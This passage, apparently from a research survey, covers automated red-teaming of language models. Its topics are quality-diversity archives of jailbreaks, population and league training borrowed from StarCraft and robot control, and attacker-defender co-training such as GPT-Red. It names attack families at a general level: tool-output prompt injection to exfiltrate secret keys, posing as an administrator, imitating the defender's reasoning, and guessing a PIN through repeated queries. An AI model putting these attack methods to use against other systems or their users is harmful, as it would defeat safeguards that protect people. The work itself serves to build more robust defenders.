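An archive preserves variety only along its descriptors. If these are topic and prompt length, every cell could hold the same trick. Adding attack style as a descriptor makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for similar wording, their archive's attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but its Self-BLEU, which is higher when prompts are more alike, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells.

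*T-MAP* (2026), an archive search for attacks on agents that use tools, checks for hidden repetition by counting the different sequences of tool calls that achieved the harmful goal. On average, about 37 of the 64 cells in its grid ended with a successful attack, but all the attacks tried in a run produced only about 22 different successful sequences. So at least 15 of the successful cells must have repeated another cell's sequence under a different style or risk category.

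Even a grid with perfect descriptors would not prove that a defender is robust. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines what coverage can prove. Process reward models grade each step of reasoning, and the attacks in this study edit a correct math solution so that its answer becomes wrong but its grade rises. The paper distinguishes cells that the search has visited, cells where it has found a working attack, and cells that training has repaired. A cell counts as repaired only if someone has established an upper limit on the score of every possible attack in it. The same argument applies to jailbreaks.

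Suppose a share ρ of the cells is repaired with an upper limit of ε, and that no attack in the other cells can score above U after training. Then the average over cells of the worst possible score is at most

ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U,

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can exceed ε. With ρ = 0.96, ε = 0.05 and U = 1, the average is at most 0.088. But the worst cell can still have a score of 1, and an adversary is free to use only that cell. Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose worst score was 1 at the start. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst remaining score at 0.95. At 96% coverage it was still 0.62.

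A limit on the worst case needs more structure. There must be a distance d between attacks and a constant L such that scores differ by at most L times the distance. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. If every tested attack scores at most ε, then for any attack z whose nearest tested attack is b,

score(z) ≤ score(b) + L · d(z, b) ≤ ε + L · r.

This condition is very hard to meet for language models. If a judge scores attacks 0 or 1, and two attacks 0.01 apart get opposite scores, L must be at least 100. The bound is then uninformative unless every possible attack is within 0.01 of a tested one, which an archive of a few hundred prompts can't ensure.

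A search gives only a lower limit on the defender's vulnerability, since failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. In Rainbow Teaming, fine-tuning had repaired almost the whole grid when judged by the held-out prompts, but the new search found working attacks in 39% of it.

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether an archive provides better training data. Before fine-tuning, a search found exploits on 8 of 54 math problems. After fine-tuning on attacks from the archive, a new search found exploits on 2 to 4 problems. After fine-tuning on the same number of attacks from other sources, it found them on 2, whether those attacks were chosen at random, by trying every cell, or for strength alone. The archive had little variety here because all the exploits found for training used the same trick of adding plausible verification steps. Still, the result is a reason not to credit the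 archive for gains that any set of working attacks might bring.

### Choosing the descriptors and the grid size

If the aim is a defender that resists new methods, at least one descriptor should be the method of attack. Topic is a useful second descriptor, partly because it shows where a defender is weak. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same archive search against four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 12% of the archived attacks worked on Gemma 4, but 53% of those about misinformation did. For prompt injections, the consequence of the attack and the place where the agent reads it can replace topic. A model should assign the labels after reading the finished attack, and developers should check a sample by hand.

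Every added descriptor multiplies the number of cells. *T-MAP* made 300 attempts for 64 cells, or about five per cell. The Gemma study made about 10,000 for 288 cells, or about 35 per cell. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success in a given cell, five attempts find a working attack 41% of the time, and 35 attempts find one 97% of the time. With a small budget, we can therefore infer little about the defender from an empty or weak cell. Mouret and Clune suggest starting with large cells and dividing them during the search. On a very small grid, MAP-Elites may have no advantage over simpler methods. On the 25 cells of Shihab and Afrin's grid, random edits and systematic enumeration each found exploits in 48% of cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 40% with the same number of attempts.

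### Re-scoring and sampling the archive

In co-training, stored scores go out of date whenever the defender trains. If a cell's occupant scored 0.9 before an update and would score 0 now, the archive will reject a new attack that scores 0.6, even though it is the only one in that cell that works. The developer should therefore run every stored attack against the new defender before the search resumes. One attacker update in Tava's runs used 1,536 attacks, so re-scoring 154 cells takes only about a tenth as many replies. Testing each attack several times also helps, because an attack that got one lucky reply can otherwise hold its cell for a long time.

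Tests across separate models suggest how much the scores of archived attacks could change as the defender is updated. When Mitra replayed each Gemma archive on the other generations, 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 12% to 34% on the model they were evolved against. Samvelyan and colleagues found that attacks transferred better, keeping about half their success rate on average, but the rate on a new model ranged from 1% to 93%. A single defender update should usually change scores less than a switch to a different model does.

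Re-scoring needs a judge that checks for harm as well as refusal. The first version of the Gemma study counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. The judge in the revised version is also imperfect. A larger model checked 46 replies that this judge had labeled harmful and confirmed only 34 of the labels.

Training the defender on attacks drawn at random from all cells with a working attack favors methods that work on many topics. If role play works on ten topics and translation on two, role play would make up 83% of the examples. Choosing the method first and then the topic gives each method half. One attack per cell is also too few to teach the defender much about a method, so it helps to store several, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* does, or to combine archives from separate searches, as Samvelyan and colleagues did. Most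 of the sample should come from cells where the current defender still fails, with some from cells where it no longer fails, to prevent forgetting. The batch should also include harmless requests written in the same styles, as in Self-RedTeam.

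## Populations and leagues in games and robot control

A population stores the models that write attacks, whereas an archive stores only the attacks. A defender trained on a stored attack can learn to refuse that fixed text and little else, but a stored attacker can use its old methods to write new attacks whenever the defender trains against it. Most of the evidence on training against populations comes from games and simulated robots, where matches take little compute and a program can score them exactly.

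### Why the latest opponent is not enough

Suppose there are three attack families, and training a defender to resist one makes it less resistant to the other two. Attacks succeed with probability 0.1 if they come from the family it resists and 0.7 otherwise.

| Defender | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to family 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tuned to family 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
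| Tuned to family 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Equal mix of the three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One network with all three patches | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attacker starts with attack family 1, and the defender learns to resist it. When the attacker switches to family 2, the defender learns to resist that and forgets family 1. The same happens with family 3, after which the attacker can return to family 1. Every update improves one side's score by 0.6, so the training curves appear to show progress, but the defender's worst case stays at 0.7 throughout.

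A developer could keep all three defenders and choose one at random for each request. If defender i answers a share p_i of the requests, attacks from family i succeed with probability 0.7 − 0.6p_i. At least one share must be a third or less, so in any mix, attacks from at least one family succeed at least half the time. With five independent attempts at those odds, an attacker would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

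A single network that learned all three patches would lower the worst case to 0.1. So for a developer who plans to deploy one model, old opponents are useful because they keep all three families in training, not because they help build a mixture of defenders.

In rock-paper-scissors, no such network is possible, because the move that beats rock loses to scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player v has a rating f(v), and the result against w is f(v) − f(w), so a player that beats the latest opponent also beats all the weaker ones before it. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others, and training against the latest opponent can go on forever without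 progress. The cycle in the three-family example comes from forgetting, so better training could remove it. Some conflicts between patches may be harder to remove, for instance if resisting one family makes the defender refuse harmless requests.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general way to choose opponents from everything learned so far. They call it policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an oracle being any procedure that finds a strong reply to given opponents. Here that procedure is reinforcement learning. Applied to attackers and defenders, it works as follows:

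1. Test every saved attacker against every saved defender and enter the success rates in a payoff table, with a row for each attacker and a column for each defender.
2. Compute a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders from the table. One common choice is the Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add the new row and column, fill in the missing entries, and repeat.

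Putting all the weight on the latest opponent would bring back the cycle. Weighting all past opponents equally gives an older method called fictitious play.

The next table applies PSRO to the three families, starting with an attacker that uses family 1. For simplicity, the two sides take turns, and a defender learns only the patches it needs against its training opponents.

| New model | Attackers in the equilibrium mixture | Success rate at equilibrium |
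|---|---|---|
| Defender tuned to family 1 | Family 1 | 0.1 |
| Attacker using family 2 | Family 2 | 0.7 |
| Defender tuned to family 2 | Half family 1, half family 2 | 0.4 |
| Attacker using family 3 | Family 3 | 0.7 |
| Defender tuned to family 3 | One third each | 0.5 |
| Defender with all three patches | Any mixture | 0.1 |

After the fifth step, no attacker can do better than 0.5, so only the defender can still improve. It now trains against all three families at once, and a network with enough capacity can learn all three patches. In the worst case, PSRO has to list every strategy in the game before it finds the equilibrium, which is easy with three families but impractical when the strategies include every possible way to phrase an attack.

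The table also shows a danger in deploying only the newest defender. When the attacker using family 3 appears, the equilibrium drops the other two attackers, because the saved defenders as a group already handle them. The next defender trains on family 3 alone, and nothing in its training rewards keeping the older patches. Lanctot and colleagues similarly note that responses to an equilibrium may not generalize to situations the equilibrium never reaches. They therefore guarantee every saved policy a minimum share of the matches, γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.4, which brought their players closest to equilibrium in a small poker game, each of three attackers would get at least 13% of the matches.

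Experiments by Lanctot and colleagues show how badly agents can overfit to a training partner. In a game of laser tag, pairs of agents learned together and earned points for tagging each other. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in the random seed. Average scores fell by 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps of increasing size. With a parallel version of PSRO that had ten levels of policies, the losses were 6%, 8% and 15%. On the largest map, five levels were almost as good as ten, but with three levels the loss was 25%.

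Those figures are for players that draw from the whole mixture of learned policies. When only the highest-level policy played, the losses were 15%, 27% and 12%, still far below those of ordinary training. This comparison is more relevant to a developer deploying one model. However, the new partners came from the same training procedure, so the test resembles facing another attacker trained the same way rather than one from an unseen attack family.

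### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known league. StarCraft II is a war game with three playable races and many strategies that beat one another in cycles. The resulting system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of human players.

The league contains frozen copies of its agents, saved at intervals, which Vinyals and colleagues call players. Twelve agents keep learning, in three roles:

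| Role | Agents | Opponents | Return to starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% saved main exploiters and older main agents it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, plus older versions for practice while it wins less than 20% of games | Every time it is saved |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | With a 25% chance when it is saved |

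The program saves an exploiter once the exploiter beats all its targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player in general. DeepMind (2019) explained that exploiters are meant to expose flaws in the other players, as a friend might practice one strategy to help someone prepare. Resetting exploiters keeps them from settling on whatever worked last time, as it does for the attackers in Active Attacks.

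The league also chooses difficult opponents more often. If agent A beats saved player B with probability x, B is chosen with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favors the hardest players more strongly. Suppose a defender blocks 99%, 90% and 50% of the attacks from three saved attackers. With p = 1, the weights are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, so the attackers supply about 2%, 16% and 82% of the training attacks. With equal shares, a third of the training attacks would come from an attacker that almost never succeeds.

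For agents that are struggling, the weight is x(1 − x), which is largest for evenly matched opponents. This weight is also the variance of a win-or-lose reward, and its square root is the standard deviation that sets the size of a GRPO update. An attacker that can't beat the current defender could use the same rule to practice on older defenders until it has some successes to learn from.

Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways to choose opponents, using one map and one race. Elo is a rating of playing strength. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, which measures forgetting.

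| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest agent gives almost the best Elo but by far the worst forgetting, so a developer who tracked only average strength would see little reason to keep old opponents. Training against only past players avoids forgetting but produces a much weaker agent in the same number of steps, so a large share of training should still be against the current opponent.

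Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about two games in three under the formula Vinyals and colleagues use. The opponents for these ratings included 40 early players from a full league run, half of them league exploiters, which may favor agents trained against exploiters. The main agents also improved steadily against 17 held-out strategies chosen by hand from human play. Since their training included strategies sampled from human games, some of those 17 were probably familiar.

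Human games contributed more than exploiters did. An agent that only started from a model of human play reached an Elo of 1,020. Penalizing it for departing from that model raised its Elo to 1,400, and rewarding it for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The league therefore did not have to discover most of StarCraft's strategies by itself. *MAGIC*'s 20 ways of rewriting a request similarly give a jailbreak attacker strategies it does not have to discover, on a much smaller scale.

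A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, trains exploiters to pursue specified goals and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters do. Attacker training could similarly assign each attacker a family of attacks, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* assigns styles.

### Measuring a population by its results

A developer with several attackers needs to know whether they differ. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes differences in what players do from differences in how they fare against opponents, and notes that the field has no consistent definition of diversity. A developer can use embedding distance and family labels to compare what attackers do, and the payoff table to compare how they fare.

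Balduzzi and colleagues define effective diversity from the table. Let φ(i, j) be player i's result against player j, positive for a win and negative for a loss, and let p be the equilibrium mixture. Then

d = Σ p_i · p_j · max(φ(i, j), 0),

where the sum runs over all pairs. Rock, paper and scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, have an equilibrium of one third each. Three of the nine ordered pairs are wins, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change this, because the two copies share the original third between them. If one player beats all the others, d is 0. Players that lose in new ways add nothing.

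This formula requires both sides to choose from the same set of players, so it doesn't apply directly to attackers and defenders. The idea that copies add nothing does carry over, because two attackers with the same row in the payoff table are interchangeable against the saved defenders:

| Attacker | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: claims that the task is finished | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
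| B: makes the same claim in other words | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C: poses as an administrator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| D: alternates between A and C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

B has the same row as A, and D's row is the average of A's and C's, so neither B nor D adds anything to A and C, however different their texts look. For example, RL-Hammer's irrelevant opening questions probably would not have changed its row much.

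This measure depends on which defenders are in the table. If no saved defender resists either A or C, their rows are identical even though they use different methods. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that a player who looks useless may belong to a cycle that hasn't yet shown up in the population. Payoffs are therefore better evidence that two attackers differ than that they are the same, so a developer should keep the family labels as well.

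Payoffs can also guide training. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) adds a diversity bonus when training each new player and proves that this strictly enlarges the set of payoff rows the population can produce by mixing. Balduzzi and colleagues instead train each player in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or ties with. In two games about dividing limited resources, this produced stronger populations than training against the equilibrium, training against all past players equally, or plain self-play. They also considered training players on their weaknesses, but this made the players more alike. Rock, for example, became more like scissors.

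For attackers, this suggests letting each specialist build on what already works for it. The defender should instead work on its weaknesses, since its purpose is to have none. The method also has a failure mode that could be serious for language models. If every opponent has its own narrow flaw, the population fills up with specialists whose exploits each work on only one opponent. An attacker could keep finding odd phrasings that fool one saved defender, and each would count as new.

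### One adversary or several

Robot control offers a more direct test of whether several attackers produce a better defender. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary pushed on their feet or bodies. The robot and the adversary took turns learning. These robots coped better with changes in mass and friction than robots trained without an adversary.

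Vinitsky, Du and colleagues argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that a single adversary can be too predictable. For example, if a robot learns to walk east while the adversary always blows wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or turns. Making one adversary's pushes random doesn't help much, because pushes drawn afresh at every moment tend to cancel out. With several adversaries, some can blow steadily from the north and others from the south, so the robot has to prepare for both.

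Their method draws one adversary at random for each trial and updates it along with the robot. It has no novelty reward and relies on random starting weights to make the adversaries differ. Each adversary can add a limited amount to the robot's movements. Total simulated experience is the same for every population size, so each of five adversaries gets about a fifth of the practice a single one would.

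In one test, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own but very poorly against those from other runs, while robots trained with three did well against both. This could also mean that the three adversaries were weak, so the more important test changes the physics. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs and eight held-out combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the robot and the floor.

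| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Randomized physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, but the gain ranged from 75% on Hopper to 2% on Ant. Five adversaries were better than three only on Half-Cheetah, and on Ant they were no better than one. In a separate test on Hopper with up to eleven adversaries, performance rose until there were three and then tended to decline. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary in a large population gets too little training, but they did not test this.

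Even Hopper's large average gain comes from only some of the tests. On five of the eight, going from one adversary to three raised the reward from 1,140–1,200 to 2,080–2,240. On the other three, it rose only from about 500 to 600, and robots trained with no adversary scored about 560. Robots trained with randomized physics scored about 1,700 on the same three tests, so higher rewards were possible and the population lacked something that mattered there. On one of Ant's hardest tests, larger populations did worse, with rewards of 420, 210 and 160 for one, three and five adversaries, although the spreads between runs were about as large as these differences. A defender's results against new attack families are also worth breaking down by family, since an average can hide a family against which the training did nothing.

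The last column shows results for training with randomly chosen mass and friction and no adversary. This method did best on two robots and worst on the third, which sacrificed performance everywhere else to handle low friction. A better range of friction values fixed this. The closest equivalent for language models is a fixed collection of attacks written by people who know which families of attack matter. Depending on how well they choose, it may beat a population of trained attackers or fail badly.

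It's unclear whether the populations helped because their adversaries were diverse. Vinitsky and colleagues did not measure how different the adversaries were, and they suggest that a larger population may be more likely to contain a strong one. Training several adversaries separately and keeping only the strongest would help distinguish the two explanations.

Overfitting to one adversary remains a problem in newer work. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tested driving policies against adversaries from several training methods. Policies trained with existing methods often held up against their own method's attacks but did worse against others. The proposed method, whose adversary keeps searching for rare failures, held up better on average across six learning algorithms. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity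 and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) also reports gains against stronger, unseen adversaries and under changed friction, mass and joint damping.

### When language models write the players

Some recent systems apply these methods to programs written by a language model, which brings them closer to red teaming. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and a MAP-Elites archive keeps the best of each kind. The winner joins the list of opponents that the next round's program must beat.

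After one round, each program was a specialist. Together the specialists beat or tied 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. With more rounds against the growing list, individual programs beat more of the human-written programs they had not faced before, and the winners of independent runs behaved more alike.

Defenders should become generalists, but training attackers against every past defender may push them all toward the same all-purpose attack. A developer who wants varied training data might do better to collect specialist attackers, each trained against one defender, since together the specialists covered 96% of the human-written programs. AlphaStar's split between main agents and exploiters allows for both general defenders and varied attackers.

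*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) keeps an archive of programs for each side. A language model writes a program after seeing some existing ones, then judges whether it is really new. If so, the program joins the archive. Otherwise, it must beat its nearest neighbor to take that neighbor's place. In a game where one side tries to extract a password from a language model, the attacking programs broke six levels of defense, and the same method then found patches. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) similarly uses language models in PSRO to generate policies that people can read.

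### What carries over to language

Training against a single current opponent encourages overfitting and forgetting. This result appeared in laser tag, StarCraft and robot control, with different algorithms, so it is the most likely to carry over to red teaming. The sizes of the gains are less likely to carry over, because red teaming differs from these settings.

A jailbreak is harder to score than a StarCraft match because a judge has to decide whether it succeeded, while a match has a definite winner. Suppose that in the earlier example, all the wins of the attacker with a 50% success rate come from harmless replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Choosing the hardest opponents first would give that attacker 82% of the defender's training, and the defender would mostly learn to avoid those harmless replies. A second judge should therefore check an attacker's successes before that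 attacker gets a large share of the training. Prompt injections that a program can score are closer to games in this respect.

The payoff table must also measure usefulness. If it recorded only attack success rates, a defender that refuses everything would have the best column, and the equilibrium would put all its weight on that defender. One remedy is to add a row for an ordinary user with harmless requests and count each refusal of them as a loss for the defender. The developer must then decide how many of these refusals are as bad as one successful attack. In a game, the rules would normally determine this.

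Robot-control adversaries and language-model attackers also differ in where their variety comes from. Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries start from random weights and choose among pushes in a few directions, so some are likely to discover each direction by chance. Attackers built from the same language model all start with the same habits. RL-Hammer did find different strategies with different random seeds, so chance may still help, but starting attackers from different base models or different sets of example attacks seems more reliable. Even so, Dharna and colleagues note that agents able to beat world champions may be vulnerable to new opponents, as Go programs have been.

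A payoff table for language models takes far less compute than AlphaStar's league, in which each of the 12 learning agents used 32 specialized chips for 44 days. With 20 saved attackers, 20 saved defenders and the 208 test attacks in Tava's protocol, a full table takes 83,200 replies. Adding one model to each side takes another 8,528, about as many as five or six of Tava's attacker updates. Saved models don't change, so their entries never have to be re-scored, unlike an archive's scores against a defender that is still learning. But with 208 attacks, each entry has a standard error of about 3.5 points when half of them succeed, and more if attacks on the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

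Researchers are trying to reduce the number of matches, judging by the titles of *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026). Kumar and colleagues used an embedding of a Core War program's code to predict how many opponents the program would beat, which explained 46% of the variation. A predictor with that accuracy could help decide which matches to run first but could not replace them.

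A developer can also do without the full table, because choosing opponents for the current defender requires only that defender's success rate against each saved attacker, which training already produces. If the attackers are adapters on one base model, saving one every few rounds takes little storage. A reasonable first version would draw about half of the attacks from the current attacker and the rest from saved ones, favoring those that still succeed but guaranteeing each a small share. These proportions come from work on StarCraft and would need tuning.

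The swap test is just as easy to adopt. A developer can run the whole loop twice with different seeds and test each defender against the other run's attackers. If those attackers succeed much more often than the defender's own, the defender has overfitted to its own. Similar success rates are less informative, because both runs may have found the same few families of attack.

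## Pools of language-model attackers and defenders

Researchers tried population methods in red teaming as early as 2023, but most later co-training systems still pair one attacker with one defender. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), for example, trains a single pair for agent tasks and gives more weight to tasks the current defender can learn from. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a pool of defenders but only one attacker.

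### An early population of attackers

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the PSRO method from the previous section to red teaming, with populations of both attackers and defenders. The models had 3 billion parameters and wrote at most 50 tokens per turn in training, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

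Each game is a conversation with three user messages. The first comes from a dataset, and the attacker writes the other two after seeing the defender's replies. A toxicity model scores each exchange, and a score above 0 counts as harmful.

Both populations start with one model and grow by one in each iteration. Each new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model and trains for about 20,000 conversations against defenders drawn from the equilibrium mixture. Each new defender trains against the attackers in the same way.

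Ma and colleagues measure how close the mixtures are to equilibrium by tracking exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain by switching to their best responses. Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. The true value may be higher, because training may not find the best responses.

Diversity enters as a bonus. A new attacker π maximizes

U(π) + τ · Σ D(ζ_i, ζ_j),

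where U is its payoff against the defender mixture, ζ_i is a vector computed from the text that attacker i has written, and D is the distance between two such vectors. The sum runs over all pairs in the population, including the new attacker. The convergence proof requires the weight τ to shrink to zero, so it promises an approximate equilibrium but not a varied one.

The baselines trained one side against a fixed opponent. Ma and colleagues then matched these models against models from the populations:

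| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

Each baseline beat the opponent it had trained against and lost to one from the population. This is clear evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show that a population is the only remedy. The population models also faced opponents that had been learning, and the attackers had a diversity bonus, so a single pair that kept learning might have done as well.

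The attackers also faced eight open models they had never trained against. On the third message, the average ASR was 13% for the attacker that had only been fine-tuned, 12% for the baseline, 14% for a population attacker from iteration 5 and 32% for one from iteration 12. The gain therefore appeared late, after the population had used many times the baseline's compute. Ma and colleagues chose the two population attackers to show what the most aggressive members of the population could do.

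The population's prompts stayed more varied than the single attacker's, as measured by word overlap. Its members also differed in the topics they covered. Violence was the main topic in 26% of one attacker's prompts but 1% to 6% of the prompts from four others. As with the harm categories discussed earlier, these differences in topic are weak evidence that the attackers used different methods.

Ma and colleagues believe that red teaming contains cycles like those in StarCraft, because the variance of the payoffs rose and then fell during training. But variance can also rise because some models are simply stronger than others. Three attackers and three defenders whose results go around in a circle, as in the three-family example, would be evidence of a cycle.

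### GPT-Red's training loop

Wallace and colleagues list this work among the closest to their own. GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a suite of OpenAI's past models, up to GPT-5.5 itself. Each iteration of the self-play algorithm has seven steps:

1. **Choose a scenario.** This consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the pool.
2. **Choose a place and a goal for the attack.** The place is usually a tool's output, and the goal might be to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also gets some information about the task, such as the user's last message.
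3. **Let the attacker work.** It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one final attack. The program discards the test runs.
4. **Check the attack and the scenario.** An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. **Insert the attack.** The defender resumes its task from that point.
6. **Compute the rewards.** The program checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task. These are separate checks, so a defender can't earn full reward by quitting.
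7. **Update both models** with reinforcement learning.

The attacker benefits greatly from a tool for testing drafts. It writes an attack to a file, sends it to the defender, and gets back the defender's actions, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It can then edit the file and try again. Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker that they had not trained for the task and found that, with the same number of defender queries, it broke more tasks by revising drafts in sequence than by making independent attempts. In one task that required a secret PIN, GPT-Red used its queries to narrow down the possible numbers until it found the PIN.

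The validity checks limit the attacker to what a realistic adversary could do. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own instruction files. Programs and language models check the attack's format and sometimes its length. For jailbreaks, the checks reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, and conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Without these checks, an attacker could find one invalid shortcut that works everywhere and stop exploring other attacks.

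Most scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities, including web browsing, email, calendars, function calls, coding and reading images. Others test direct prompt injections and jailbreaks, though GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several turns. This range gives the attacker many goals and places to put an attack, but doesn't force it to use many methods.

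### The evidence on variety

Three findings bear on whether GPT-Red's opponents keep it varied.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Including many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues give no diversity scores for either setup, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

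Wallace and colleagues illustrate the effect with an early run against nine frozen defenders. At the end of the run, they tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight, and the attacks did not always work. They conclude that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

That conclusion is plausible, but attacks may also fail to transfer simply because repeated revision against one defender produced wording that works only on that defender. Two such attacks could both imitate the agent's private reasoning and still fail against each other's defenders. Labeling the attacks by family would help distinguish these explanations, as would letting the attacker revise each attack for the new defender without changing its method. If the revised attack worked, the two defenders would share the weakness.

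Third, Wallace and colleagues report, without figures, that attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender, did worse against held-out defenders and were more likely to collapse. The run with nine defenders also kept its defenders frozen, so the two results together suggest that an attacker needs either several opponents or one that changes. The paper does not compare these two remedies experimentally.

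In the self-play runs, later attackers did better against nearly all saved defenders, old and new. The attacks moved from simple attempts to override the system message to imitations of the defender's reasoning as the defender learned to block easier attacks. On held-out direct injections, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against prompted attackers, even when the prompted attackers could test their drafts. This comparison supports training the attacker, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of variety.

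GPT-Red is a single attacker throughout, so its results support varying the defenders but do not show whether several attackers would do better than one.

### When a pool of defenders helps

A small example shows why several defenders can keep one attacker varied. Suppose that each of three defenders is weak against a different attack family:

| Attack family | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
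|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

An attacker that always uses family A succeeds a third of the time. One that first finds out which defender it faces can succeed 80% of the time, but it has to keep all three families. If s(a, j) is the success rate of family a against defender j, and there are n defenders, the gain from probing is

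G = (1/n) Σ_j max_a s(a, j) − max_a (1/n) Σ_j s(a, j).

Here G is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Adding a family D that succeeds 75% of the time against every defender reduces the gain from probing to 0.05, so probing might not be worth the effort. If D succeeded 85% of the time, G would be 0, and the attacker could drop the other three families without losing anything. A pool of defenders therefore fails to keep the attacker varied when the defenders share a weakness that is easier to exploit than their individual ones.

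The attacker must also be able to tell the defenders apart. If it doesn't know which defender it faces when it writes its attack, no mixture of families can beat the best single family on average. In the table above, it could always use A and do as well as possible. GPT-Red can use its query tool to tell the defenders apart. If an attacker writes each prompt in one attempt, the developer could name the defender in its instructions, although Wallace and colleagues did not test this.

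Models often share weaknesses. GPT-Red found that imitating the defender's reasoning worked reliably on a wide range of models, so at least one of its attacks was close to family D. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Successive versions of one model may therefore make a poor pool, since an attack that works on the newest version will often work on the older ones too.

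Models from different companies can also share weaknesses. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained a program to choose which instructions to give an attacker, using either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B as the target. When the program moved to the other target without retraining, one version kept 86% of the success rate from training on that target directly, and a more aggressive version kept 98%. This suggests that changing the target would not have forced the program to learn much that was new, though the success rates are for whole collections of attacks and don't show that any single attack worked on both models.

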